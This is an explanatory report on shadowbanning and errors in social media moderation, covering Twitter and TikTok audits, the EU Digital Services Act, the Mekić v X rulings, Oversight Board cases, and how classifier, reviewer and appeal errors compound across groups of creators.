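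Companies have also blamed reduced reach on technical faults. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem* gives two examples that the companies called large-scale glitches. In 2018, Twitter's search bar briefly stopped completing the names of several prominent Republicans. In 2020, during the George Floyd protests, TikTok sharply reduced how often Black Lives Matter activists' videos appeared in For You feeds.

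In *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, Cotter (2023) uses "black box gaslighting" to describe how platforms can exploit their authority over their own algorithms to make users doubt what they know. Users can also be wrong, and a platform's denial may be true, so outsiders need some way to check.

### Testing millions of Twitter accounts

Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) tested the glitch explanation in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*. In April 2020, their software checked more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for search suggestion bans, search bans and ghost bans. It started with four groups of accounts and followed replies and retweets to the people those accounts had interacted with.

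| Starting accounts | Share of profiles in their networks with a shadowban |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen users | 2.34% |
| Suspected bots | 1.97% |
| Famous users | 0.74% |
| Members of the French parliament | 0.50% |

Search suggestion bans were the most common restriction and ghost bans the least common. The tests detect only restrictions that an outsider can confirm, so the true shares could be higher.

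One network of 703 accounts contained about 319 shadowbanned ones, when a bug that struck 2.34% of users at random should have produced about 16. Across the random users' networks, accounts connected to a shadowbanned account were about four times as likely as average to be shadowbanned. A model in which bans spread between connected accounts, like an infection, fitted the data much better than one in which they fell at random.

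This is strong evidence against a random bug, but software faults needn't be random. A classifier that misclassified one community's slang as abuse would restrict people who talk to each other, producing the same clusters. A justified crackdown on a network of spammers would also produce them. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations. The profile data it used, such as numbers of followers and posts, didn't include creators' race, gender or disability.

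For *Silenced on social media* (2023), Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes repeatedly checked a sample of about 25,000 American accounts for shadowbans in 2020 and 2021. They found that shadowbans were fairly rare and more likely to affect accounts that behaved like bots. In the later research poster that lists the four kinds of ban, Jaidka and colleagues report that 6.2% of accounts were shadowbanned at least once in six rounds of testing. This is compatible with Le Merrer and colleagues' 2.34%, which comes from a single round and excludes reply downtiering.

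Accounts that tweeted very often or posted uncivil messages were also more likely to have a ban, which suggests that many of the restrictions affected the accounts they were meant for. But in 2020, bans were also associated with hashtags such as #BLM and #Pride, though this association had disappeared by 2021. It may have come from a classifier that flagged those subjects as suspect during the protests. Because bots and opponents also use popular hashtags, the result can't show that Black or LGBTQ creators lost more reach than other people who posted as often and in the same tone.

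### Why a fall in views proves little

In a survey of 1,006 social media users described by Inforrm, 9.2% said a platform had shadowbanned them, which measures belief rather than the number of shadowbans. In a representative American survey cited by Ibrahim and Girmay, the most common sign people relied on to reach this conclusion was a drop in engagement (44%), while 42% checked whether their posts were visible from a second account. Users in interview studies have also treated a difference in views between two similar posts as proof.

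Checking from a second account is a good way to detect a search ban. A drop in views is weak evidence of any restriction, because views also fall when followers lose interest, a subject goes out of fashion or the platform changes its ranking for everybody. Creators are particularly likely to notice a drop after a hit, when their next few posts would probably do worse anyway.

High view counts can also hide a restriction. Annika, a 21-year-old German who posted dance videos, was on TikTok's list of special users. Two of her videos had gone viral about a year before Netzpolitik's report, and her following had grown from 800 to more than 22,000. She learned of the list from the journalists. Her following might have grown faster without the restriction, but she could not have known that from her own figures.

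#### An audit of political accounts on TikTok

Ibrahim and Girmay's audit shows how easily even researchers can mistake ordinary differences in view counts for suppression. From April 3 to April 28, 2026, they followed 67 accounts that took opposing sides on American immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, or Israel and Palestine. They recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos every hour, for a total of 556,946 readings, and divided the counts by the number of followers.

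Treating every reading as a separate piece of evidence gave a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰ that so large a gap between the two sides on Israel and Palestine would arise by chance. Giving each account a single value instead showed no significant gap on any of the three topics.

The first result was a statistical artifact, because each hourly reading of a video is almost identical to the one before. The 173,050 readings of videos on the three topics contained about as much information as 960 independent videos, and the videos came from only a few dozen accounts. To confirm the problem, the researchers repeatedly assigned accounts to sides at random, so that any gap would be due to chance. The hourly analysis still produced a statistically significant gap 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the analysis by account.

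The sides also differed in ways that affect views per follower. The pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic and typically had 3.6 times as many followers as the pro-Israel ones. Among the accounts posting about Trump, ten times as many followers generally brought only about 5.4 times as many views. At that rate, views per follower would fall by almost half as an account's following grew tenfold, even without any restriction.

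The immigration sample was too small to be useful, and on the other two topics the audit could rule out only fairly large gaps. It measured the gap as the chance that an account from one side outperforms an account from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. The results are compatible with a gap of up to about 0.5 against the anti-Trump or pro-Palestinian accounts, which would mean their opponents outperformed them in three of every four comparisons. Comparing two sides also can't show whether TikTok restricted a particular account.

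Viewers liked, shared and saved anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos more often per view. Ibrahim and Girmay think a more engaged audience explains the pattern better than suppression does, though they acknowledge that high engagement doesn't rule out suppression. A restriction could even raise engagement per view if it meant that mainly the creator's followers saw a video, because they are probably keener than strangers.

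#### The cost of not knowing

Creators have to plan around restrictions they can't confirm. For *Dialing it Back*, Kojah, Zhang and colleagues interviewed eight creators and had them keep diaries. The creators, who included women, pole dancers, plus-size people and LGBTQIA+ people, described lost income and extra unpaid work as they tried to avoid or limit shadowbans. A sample of eight is too small to show how common shadowbans are, or whether these creators face more than others do. But a creator who tones down a harmless post for fear of a restriction is worse off even if the platform would never have restricted it.

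### Meta's cut in demotions

In January 2025, Meta said it was demoting, or reducing the reach of, "too much content that our systems predict might violate our standards", as quoted in Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. It decided to drop most of these demotions. It had already stopped demoting posts that were waiting for a fact-checker's verdict, although it still demoted posts that fact-checkers had found to be false.

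The change should help creators whose harmless posts get inflated scores. EFF supported moves toward freer expression and cited reports that Meta's moderation mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. It hoped the looser restrictions would apply to everyone's posts, not just those about heated American political topics.

But many of the posts that Meta used to demote probably did break a rule, and without demotion they spread unrestricted until somebody removes them. Platformer makes this criticism of the fact-checking change, which let hoaxes spread more widely before anyone had checked them. Some of the creators who gain from fewer mistaken demotions are also common targets of abuse, so they may see more abuse. Meta would have to compare both effects for each group to find out whether these creators are better off overall.

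### The duty to give reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act makes many shadowbans illegal. Article 17 requires a platform to give the user a "statement of reasons" when it restricts a post's visibility, including by demotion, because the post is illegal or against the platform's terms. The platform must explain what it did, for how long, on what facts and under which law or rule. It must also disclose any use of automation and tell the user how to challenge the decision.

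Ordinary ranking falls outside this duty. A platform that places a video low in a feed because it predicts that few people will watch it isn't enforcing a rule, so it owes the creator no explanation. TikTok could have tried to describe its appearance rules as ordinary ranking, since their stated purpose was to keep new users interested. Another provision, Article 14, would have been harder to avoid. Leerssen notes that it requires platforms to state in their terms any restrictions they impose on what users post, and TikTok kept its appearance rules secret.

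Techdirt objects that Article 17 makes platforms explain their decisions to trolls, and that it could effectively outlaw shadowbanning malicious users, which works only if they don't notice. Leerssen accepts that explanations could help spammers and criminals evade moderation and could be costly to provide at scale. He considers these worries mostly theoretical for now, because so many platforms seem not to comply.

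#### Mekić v X

Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, had over 20,000 followers on X. On October 11, 2023, he posted about criticism of an EU proposal to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. X's automated system for detecting such material restricted his whole account in response. His name stopped appearing in suggestions, his posts disappeared from search results, and people who didn't follow him no longer saw them in their timelines.

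X didn't tell him. He found out two days later from other users and wrote to the company, which sent a standard reply. In January 2024, after he had gone to court, X's lawyers confirmed that the post had triggered the restriction. They said X had lifted it after looking into the post further and finding that it broke no rule. The restriction had ended in October, months before he received this explanation.

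On July 5, 2024, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) found that X had breached Article 17. X argued that the article covers specific posts, not whole accounts, but the court held that hiding an account also hides its posts. X also argued that it couldn't be expected to explain itself at such a scale. The court replied that the law places extra duties on large platforms because of their size.

Even so, the court refused to formally declare that X had acted unlawfully, since Mekić now knew the reasons and hadn't claimed any harm. It did declare a breach of contract. X's terms allowed it to withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason, which the court considered unfair to consumers. Mekić received the $1.87 he had asked for, the price of about six days of his $9.68 monthly subscription. The court based the award on the contract, though Leerssen calls it the first award of damages under the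 Digital Services Act.

The day before, the same court had ruled on Mekić's separate claim under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). According to Pinsent Masons, the court ordered X to explain the automated decision and to disclose his "reputation scores" and the notes in Guano, an internal system that records moderation actions on an account. X released the notes with large parts blacked out, citing trade secrets, and appealed.

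In April 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and rejected most of X's objections, as ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports. X had warned that disclosure would help people get around its systems, but it couldn't explain how showing this user his own labels would do so. The court let X withhold employees' names. It also let X withhold the exact times of automated actions, which bots could use to work out how quickly the systems respond. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports a penalty of €4,000 a day for not complying.

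The ruling gives creators in the EU a way to find out what a platform has recorded about them, even if it never sent them a notice. A creator could use those records to tell whether software imposed a restriction alone or an employee confirmed it, which no test from outside can show. But the creator has to know enough to ask and may have to go to court for the answer, which took two and a half years in Mekić's case.

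Leerssen describes a Belgian case in which Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, won €27,279 from Meta for wrongful and undisclosed restrictions. Because the restrictions predated the Digital Services Act, the court relied on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

Both men could show that a restriction existed. A creator whose posts appear lower in other people's feeds would find that much harder to show. Leerssen expects such people to depend on regulators, auditors and researchers with access to platforms' internal data. In August 2024, the European Commission was investigating whether Facebook and Instagram had met their duties to users when they demoted political content.

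## How errors add up across review, appeal and retraining

Creators usually see only how moderation ended. A post is gone, or an account no longer opens, and several mistakes may have led there. For a group of creators, the mistakes combine like this:

rate of wrongful removal = share that software removes + (share queued × share of queued posts that reviewers remove)

These shares count only each group's harmless posts. The invented example below ignores automatic removals. In it, the software queues twice as large a share of group B's harmless posts for review as of group A's, perhaps because the classifier scores group B's posts too high.

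| | Group A | Group B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts that software queues | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| Queued harmless posts that reviewers remove | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Harmless posts lost after review | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3 |
| Wrongful removals that stand after appeals | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Harmless posts lost for good | 0.32% | 1.08% | 3.4 |

The gaps in queueing and review multiply, so group B loses harmless posts three times as often as group A after review. If reviewers wrongly removed 20% of each group's harmless queued posts, B would still lose harmless posts twice as often. To close the gap, reviewers would have to wrongly remove only 10% of B's, half their rate for A.

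Reviewers who speak group B's dialect might manage that. Reviewers could also do so by releasing nearly everything from B, but then more abuse would stay up, some of it aimed at B's own members.

Reviewers can't correct automatic removals they never see. If software also removed 0.5% of A's harmless posts and 1.5% of B's without review, B would lose harmless posts this way at three times A's rate, even if reviewers never made a mistake. At TikTok, where software carries out about 94% of removals, this part of the formula may matter more than the part for reviewers' decisions.

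### Biased reviewers or biased labels

The reviewers in the example seem to be biased against group B, since they wrongly remove 30% of its queued posts and only 20% of A's. But reviewers can lose a harmless post in two ways, by accepting a wrong "remove" label or by overriding a right "fine" label. Suppose they accept 40% of wrong labels and override 5% of right ones, whoever wrote the post. If the software labels 43% of A's queued harmless posts "remove" and 71% of B's, the reviewers remove:

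group A: 0.43 × 40% + 0.57 × 5% ≈ 20%

group B: 0.71 × 40% + 0.29 × 5% ≈ 30%

These reviewers treat both groups the same way, and the whole threefold gap comes from the classifier, so training the reviewers to avoid prejudice would not narrow it. If the classifier had labelled the same share of each group's posts "remove" and the removal totals were unchanged, the gap would have to come from the reviewers, or from B's posts being harder to judge.

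### What appeals repair

An appeal restores a post only if the creator makes one and wins:

share of wrongful removals that stand = 1 − (share that creators appeal × share of those appeals that succeed)

If creators in group A appeal 40% of their wrongful removals and win half of those appeals, 80% of the wrongful removals stand. If creators in group B also win half their appeals but appeal only 20% of their wrongful removals, 90% stand. A platform that published only the success rates of appeals would seem to treat the groups equally. Group B's creators may appeal less because they have less time or expect to lose.

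Whether appeals make the example fairer depends on the measure. For every 100,000 harmless posts from each group, appeals restore 80 of A's and 120 of B's. This reduces the difference between the groups from 800 lost posts to 760, but raises the ratio of B's losses to A's from 3 to 3.4.

#### When the second reviewer agrees with the first

A second reviewer who can see the first decision may stay close to it, as the Greek schoolteachers seemed to do, because a colleague has apparently checked it.

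Hiding the first decision removes that anchor, but two reviewers can still make the same mistake independently because some posts are hard for almost everyone. Suppose that a quarter of the harmless posts in the queue are hard, and nine in ten reviewers would wrongly remove each of them, while only one in ten would remove each of the rest. The average reviewer would then wrongly remove 30% of the harmless posts. If every creator appealed, a second reviewer who didn't know the first decision would uphold 70% of those mistakes, not 30%, because most of the wrongly removed posts would be hard ones.

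The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision describes a real example. The Board hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions and can overrule the company. In August 2021, an Indigenous artist posted a picture on Facebook of a woven shell belt depicting the story of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Canada. The work's title, "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", quoted the slogan behind such schools. The artist wrote that the post was meant only to raise awareness.

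One classifier was not very confident that the post was hate speech. Another predicted that it would reach many people, so Meta's system sent it to a reviewer, who removed it. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer also judged it to be hate speech. Meta restored the post after the Board selected the case, but took another month to tell the artist.

The second reviewer probably wasn't influenced by the first one's decision, because at the time Meta didn't tell reviewers that a user had contested an earlier decision or what it was. Both reviewers worked in the Asia-Pacific region and may have known little about residential schools, though Meta argued that the artist's stated purpose was enough to settle the matter. Meta's guidance also told moderators to lean toward removal if a post contained hate speech and its intent was unclear. Meta couldn't explain why the mistake happened twice,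 because its moderators don't record their reasons.

The Oversight Board asked Meta to test whether reviewers do better when they know that someone has contested the first decision. Meta believed that this knowledge would bias them, while the Board thought it might make them look more closely. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork* that it had already done such research. In a 2018 experiment, reviewers knew the post had been reviewed before, and users could add a comment. Only 2% of what users wrote supported reversing the decision, and many simply expressed anger. Meta's summary doesn't include whether knowing about the earlier review changed reviewers' accuracy.

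In a case the Oversight Board decided in 2026, Meta's second review found threats that its first had missed. A journalist complained about an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, and Meta removed a post that called her a "whore". In the second review, Meta identified two posts that threatened her with violence, and it then closed the account, according to the Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*. The journalist got this result by complaining to Meta employees she knew.

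### Who gets a human decision

Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The European Commission enforces the law against the largest platforms, and national authorities against the others (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

The wording doesn't plainly require a person to read every complaint, so a platform might argue that staff who check samples of the software's decisions are supervising it. Even if a person makes each decision, they can approve the software's answer without checking it.

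Many people who complained about Meta in 2026 believed that no person had considered their appeal. Meta's Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments in the accounts case. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reports that many commenters said decisions seemed automatic even on appeal. The Board told Meta to let users give written reasons and to prioritise human review in edge cases. Constantin reports that more than 60,000 users signed a petition asking for human review of appeals.

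Camille Hanson, one of the people in Constantin's article, ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had almost a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. If software alone rejected the appeal, Meta probably breached Article 20(6). But a creator cannot tell whether a refusal came from software or from a hurried reviewer.

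Meta replied that its older tools, not its new AI systems, had banned all five accounts that the New York Times asked about. That is a reasonable defence of the new systems' accuracy, but it doesn't address the complaint about appeals, because a creator needs a working appeal whichever tool made the mistake.

Prominent users can get help faster. In October 2026, Meta wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, during a national day of action. The account was visible again after about 90 minutes, but its administrators remained locked out for several hours. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, also reports that during Brazil's presidential election that month, Meta told the country's electoral court that its measures included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the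 presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta employees, but according to Constantin, nothing worked until the Times intervened. Personal contacts may help less than they used to. One Meta employee, quoted by Harrison Dupré, said it was hard to reach someone who could help "even if you know someone at Meta".

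None of these reports compares groups of creators, so they can't show whose wrongful removals are least likely to be reversed. They do suggest how a gap between groups could arise even if reviewers aren't prejudiced. If getting a mistake fixed takes fame, or help from a journalist or a friend at the company, creators who have none of these will lose more posts permanently.

### Reversal rates at the EU's dispute bodies

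*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that the EU now has eleven certified out-of-court dispute bodies for users who lose an appeal. All are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses.

One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. It overturned the platform's decision in about three-quarters of the cases in which it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Six months earlier, Glismann's *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (2026) reported that the centre had found more than 1,700 platform decisions wrong and criticised striking, recurring problems.

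An overall reversal rate, however, mixes wrongful removals with violations that platforms failed to remove. Fraud and scams made up the largest group of eligible disputes in the centre's latest report, and many of these came from people who wanted a post taken down. The centre found a violation in 86% of more than 1,000 cases about suspected scams that platforms had left up, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026).

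The rate also comes from the small minority of users who persist through two rounds of complaints. Sullivan and colleagues also worry that the fees reward dispute bodies for the number of cases rather than the quality of decisions, and they call for empirical study of the problem. For estimating how many wrongful removals each group suffers, a high reversal rate is mainly a sign that platforms' own appeals miss many mistakes, on both sides.

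### One mistaken entry and many removals

Platforms also reuse reviewers' decisions. Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have judged to break a rule, and its software compares other posts with them. A match can lead to automatic removal, a warning on the post, or guidance for a reviewer, who may then be anchored by a colleague's decision about a different post.

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a user there posted a cartoon that resembled the national police crest but showed officers beating a person on the ground. The cartoon broke no rule, but it ended up in Meta's bank of images linked to criminal organisations. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that Meta's software matched the post with the bank 16 months later, in January 2022, and removed it along with other copies.

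Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 times. Reviewers on appeal could clearly overrule the software when the mistake was obvious enough. But each successful appeal restored only that user's post and left the image in the bank. The user in the Board's case was evidently among the five who lost. Meta dropped its original reason for removing the post but upheld the removal under a different rule, against inciting violence. It later admitted that this was wrong too.

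Meta had two safeguards against such mistakes. Two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image entered this bank, so either that check failed or at least two people misjudged the cartoon. An alert system detected the successful appeals and notified engineers around the time of the removal, but nobody had acted on the alert when the Board took up the case a month later. Meta then restored the remaining copies, including those whose owners had never appealed.

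The Board wasn't allowed to publish the total number of removals. If one affected user in ten appealed, there would have been about 2,150 removals. In the formula at the start of this section, most of these would count as made by software, even though they began with a human mistake.

The Board recommended that frequent successful appeals trigger another review of a banked image. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* later described early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find patterns in false positives. Using appeals this way will work less well for groups whose members seldom appeal.

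### How reviewers' mistakes train the next classifier

An image bank applies a reviewer's decision to copies of the same picture. Retraining can extend that decision to posts that only resemble the original, because the next classifier learns from reviewers' decisions as labels.

Suppose reviewers see 100 posts from each of groups A and B, and 40 posts in each group break a rule. Reviewers correctly remove 32 of those violations in each group. They also wrongly remove 12 of A's 60 harmless posts and 18 of B's, the same 20% and 30% as before. The training data then contain 44 posts labeled as violations from A and 50 from B. If the classifier can detect a post's group from its dialect or topics, it will learn to score A's posts around 0.44 and B's around 0.50, although both scores should be 0.40.

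Group B's posts will then enter the review queue more often, and the same reviewers will wrongly remove a larger share of them. If the platform checks the new classifier against reviewers' decisions, the scores will appear perfectly calibrated for both groups.

Reviewers can pass on good judgment in the same way. If they know group B's slang and release its harmless posts, the next classifier can learn from those decisions, and fewer of B's posts will need review.

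#### Posts that nobody labels

A classifier gets no reviewer labels for posts that are never sent to review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, call this selective sampling and model it mathematically. In their model, software sorts posts into types by features such as whether they contain a sensitive word. The software can estimate how harmful a type is on average, but only a reviewer can tell whether a particular post is harmful.

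If the software removes every post containing a certain reclaimed slur without review, no reviewer labels those posts "fine", even if half of them are. The software's estimate stays wrong, so it keeps removing them. Coded insults that score too low for review can keep getting missed for the same reason. Appeals and user reports supply some of the missing labels, but only for posts that someone contests or reports.

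Since reviewers can't label everything, Lykouris and Weng propose a rule for choosing. It sends a post to review if the expected harm of deciding without a person outweighs the delay that one more queued post would cause:

review if weight × harm per period × periods the post stays relevant > number of similar posts already waiting

The harm per period is the smaller of the expected loss from keeping the post up and the expected loss from removing it. Fixed thresholds don't change with the length of the queue. Lykouris and Weng compared policies with an ideal one that had the same number of reviewers. Policies that used only software or only people fell short of the ideal by an amount that grew in proportion to how long posts stay relevant. With Lykouris and Weng's rule, the shortfall grew only with the square root of that time. If posts stay relevant 100 times as long, the shortfall is 10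 times as large rather than 100.

The rule could still disadvantage a group during a crisis. If one community suddenly posts a lot about a police killing, many similar posts will be waiting for review, so the rule will leave more of the later ones to the software.

That rule assumes the platform already knows how harmful each type is on average. When it doesn't, a common approach is to use optimistic estimates of the value of reviewing unfamiliar types, which sends more of them to people. Lykouris and Weng show that this isn't enough, because it ignores how labeling one post can improve the software's predictions about later ones. They add a separate queue for posts whose labels would be especially informative. It holds at most one post at a time, and reviewers give that post priority.

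Sending reviewers more posts works well when labels are missing, but not when labels are wrong. Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers always judge posts correctly. If reviewers misread a community's slang, sending them more posts that use it will make the classifier more confident in their mistake.

#### Learning when to ask a person

Lykouris and Weng's work belongs to a field called learning to defer, in which software learns which cases to decide and which to leave to people. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) uses content moderation as an example. The system compares people's answers with the correct labels and tries to minimise:

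total cost = cost of the software's mistakes on posts it decides + cost of people's mistakes on posts it passes on

In principle, such a system could detect that reviewers misjudge a certain dialect and stop sending them those posts, or send those posts to someone better at judging them. But if the platform uses the reviewers' own decisions as the correct labels, their measured error rate is zero by definition. The software will then be trained as if reviewers were never wrong and every disagreement with them were its own mistake.

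#### An early test of inherited judgments

Researchers worried about this inheritance well before today's language models. Binns, Veale and colleagues (*Like trainer, like bot?*, 2017) used a collection of Wikipedia comments, each rated for toxicity by ten people. About 56% of the raters were men, 29% were women, and the rest gave another gender or none. The researchers trained ten simple classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, then tested them on comments left out of the training data.

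| Trained on | Toxic comments caught, by men's ratings | Toxic comments caught, by women's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men's ratings | 46% | 42% |
| Women's ratings | 47% | 43% |

The share of toxic comments that the classifiers caught differed by only one percentage point depending on whose ratings trained them, but by four points depending on whose ratings served as the standard. The four-point gap means that the classifiers missed more of the comments women found toxic. Binns and colleagues instead describe it as more false positives on comments that women found harmless, but the rates for harmless comments were similar.

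Men and women gave similar ratings on average, so there was little difference for these classifiers to learn. Women agreed with each other slightly less than men did, which may be why their ratings were harder to predict. Classifiers should learn larger differences where raters' judgments differ more, as they do for African American English. Binns and colleagues doubted that most platforms had enough information about their raters or commenters to check for this.

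### What creators report

If these mistakes accumulate, some groups should lose more posts and accounts than others. The best-known attempt to measure this is a 2021 survey by Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*. They asked 909 American adults whether a platform had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. They recruited more transgender people, people of colour and conservatives than a representative sample would include.

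Overall, 29% of participants had lost content and 12% had lost an account. Among transgender participants, 46% had lost content, compared with 26% of cisgender participants. Among conservatives, 34% had lost content, compared with 25% of moderates. The table shows how many times higher each group's odds were after adjusting for age, income, education and other characteristics.

| Group | Compared with | Odds of losing content | Odds of losing an account |
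|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender | Not transgender | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Conservative | Moderate | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Black | White | 1.4 (not significant) | 2.5 |

Latino and Asian participants didn't differ detectably from white ones. After accounting for whether people were transgender, the researchers also found no detectable difference between lesbian, gay, bisexual and queer participants and straight ones.

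For all three groups in the table, the gap is wider for accounts than for content. Accumulating penalties could produce this pattern. In the invented example, a creator who publishes 500 harmless posts a year would wrongly lose about two of them in group A and six in group B. If the platform closed accounts after five removals in a year, and the mistakes were random, about 5% of A's creators and 72% of B's would lose their accounts, turning a threefold gap in posts into a fourteenfold gap in accounts.

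This is only a possible explanation. The survey's margins of error are wide enough that the true gaps for content and accounts could be the same. Platforms also close accounts for other reasons, such as suspected fake names.

#### Which removals were wrongful

A second survey asked people what content platforms had removed, and 207 of its respondents were conservative, transgender or Black. Haimson and colleagues classified the answers and, as far as they could, compared them with the platforms' rules. One in five conservatives had clear misinformation removed, compared with 3% of both transgender and Black participants. Among transgender participants, 21% had content removed as adult although it seemed to follow the rules. One said that within an hour a platform had removed their post about coming out, and another had pictures of cats removed. Black participants more often had posts about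 racism or racial justice removed.

More of the conservatives' removals therefore look justified, but the researchers had only the participants' descriptions of them. The researchers disclosed that they were all politically liberal and that none was Black. They tried to classify answers without regard to the participants' politics, but people can disagree about what counts as "offensive".

#### Why a survey can't separate the machine from the reviewer

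Creators see the outcome of moderation but not the steps that led to it. In the second survey, 68% of those who had lost content thought the platform had removed it, 23% blamed a user with moderator powers, and 14% weren't sure (some gave more than one answer). "The platform" could mean a classifier, a paid reviewer, or a reviewer who accepted the classifier's label.

Errors in flagging, review or appeals could each produce the same survey result. If one group loses harmless posts twice as often as another, the software may have queued twice as many of its harmless posts for review, or reviewers may have removed twice as many from equal queues. A gap would also appear if both groups had equal removals but one group's posts were restored less often on appeal. The survey can't distinguish wrongful removals from correct ones, because people often disagree with correct decisions. It also misses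 reach restrictions that users weren't told about.

A creator's risk of losing a harmless post also depends on how much they post. At the example's rates, a creator who publishes 100 harmless posts a year has a 33% chance of losing at least one in group A and a 70% chance in group B. Each harmless post is three times as likely to be removed in group B, but a creator there is only about twice as likely to lose at least one in a year. A creator in group A who publishes 200 harmless posts has a 55% chance, so a group can seem to face harsher moderation only because its members post more.

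Haimson and colleagues' results still provide evidence missing from platforms' own averages. They are a reason to look for a problem affecting transgender and Black creators in particular, and the kinds of posts people lost suggest where to look.

### The data an audit would need

To find out where a gap arises, an auditor would have to follow the same posts through every step. For each post, the records should include:

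- the score, the version of the classifier and the thresholds in force at the time
- whether software removed the post or queued it, and whether a user report, a score or a matching bank was the reason
- the label, score and highlighted words that the reviewer saw, if any
- the reviewer's decision, the time it took, and the reviewer's language and region
- any reach restriction, and how long it lasted
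- whether the creator received a notice and appealed, who or what decided the appeal, and whether a second reviewer could see the first decision
- whether the decision later entered a matching bank or a training set

The auditor would also need to know which group each creator belongs to, preferably from creators who volunteer it, because guessing from names or dialect introduces errors. A separate panel would have to judge the posts without seeing earlier decisions. The panel should include people who know the relevant community and should see the conversation surrounding each post.

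An auditor's sample must include posts that no reviewer saw. Otherwise, the auditor can calculate how often reviewers wrongly remove queued posts but not how often software queues harmless ones.

Meta lacked or withheld much of this information in the wampum belt case. It told the Board that it kept classifier predictions for at least 90 days but didn't have time to prepare the accuracy and threshold information the Board requested. It couldn't say whether reviewers were less accurate on posts from other regions, and it had not specifically researched wrongful removals of posts by Indigenous people.

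Some of the gaps came from how reviewers recorded their decisions. They marked a post as violating or non-violating, without noting why, for example that it quoted hate speech to condemn it. Meta said that recording reasons would take extra time, so reviewers would check fewer posts. Without these records, it had no ready sample of such posts for testing its software or staff.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits covering subjects that include freedom of expression. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their outlet has built a searchable library of them. A description of a platform's safeguards can help an auditor decide what to ask for, but the auditor still needs records of individual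 posts.

Even with full access, the auditor would need a large sample. Among 1,000 random harmless posts from each group in the example, reviewers would have wrongly removed about 4 of A's and 12 of B's, a difference only slightly too large to put down to chance. With 5,000 posts from each, the expected numbers would be 20 and 60, leaving little doubt that the groups' rates differ. The auditor could review fewer posts by sampling queued and removed posts more heavily, then weighting the results to match the whole platform.

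## Changes to the review process that have been tested

If an audit showed that reviewers accept too many wrong "remove" labels on one group's posts, the platform would have to change how reviewers work. Researchers have tested several ways to do that, but none of the experiments below took place in a live queue with professional reviewers. Most of the changes also take extra time, and a reviewer has only 19 seconds for each item.

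### Deciding before seeing the label

A platform can prevent reviewers from rubber-stamping the machine's label by hiding it until they have recorded a decision. Experiments on AI advice often use this order. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a person's profile, made a prediction, rated their confidence, saw an AI's prediction and then gave a final answer.

Recording a reviewer's first decision also makes it possible to measure how much they defer to the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's own answer matches the AI's, the final answer doesn't show whether they relied on the advice.

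Hiding the label seems to help when the label is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), some people saw AI suggestions while making decisions about tutoring and others did not. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw no suggestions made fewer mistakes. Among those who saw only the AI's label, tutors got 66% of these questions wrong and online participants about 76%.

Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's prediction protects creators only if reviewers stick to their decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases from a reasoning task in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People with the least confidence in their answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those with the most confidence.

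Let w be the share of wrong labels that match the reviewer's own first decision, and s the share of disagreements in which the reviewer gives way. Then:

undercorrection = w + (1 − w) × s

If w is 30%, undercorrection is 55% when reviewers switch to the AI's answer as often as the experiment's confident participants did, and 87% when they switch as often as the unsure ones. These figures are only an illustration, because the experiment's switching rates cover right and wrong AI answers together. Reviewers will often be unsure about posts from the uncertain middle of the range. A platform could avoid this switching by keeping the first reviewer's decision and sending disagreements to a second reviewer, instead of asking the first to reconsider.

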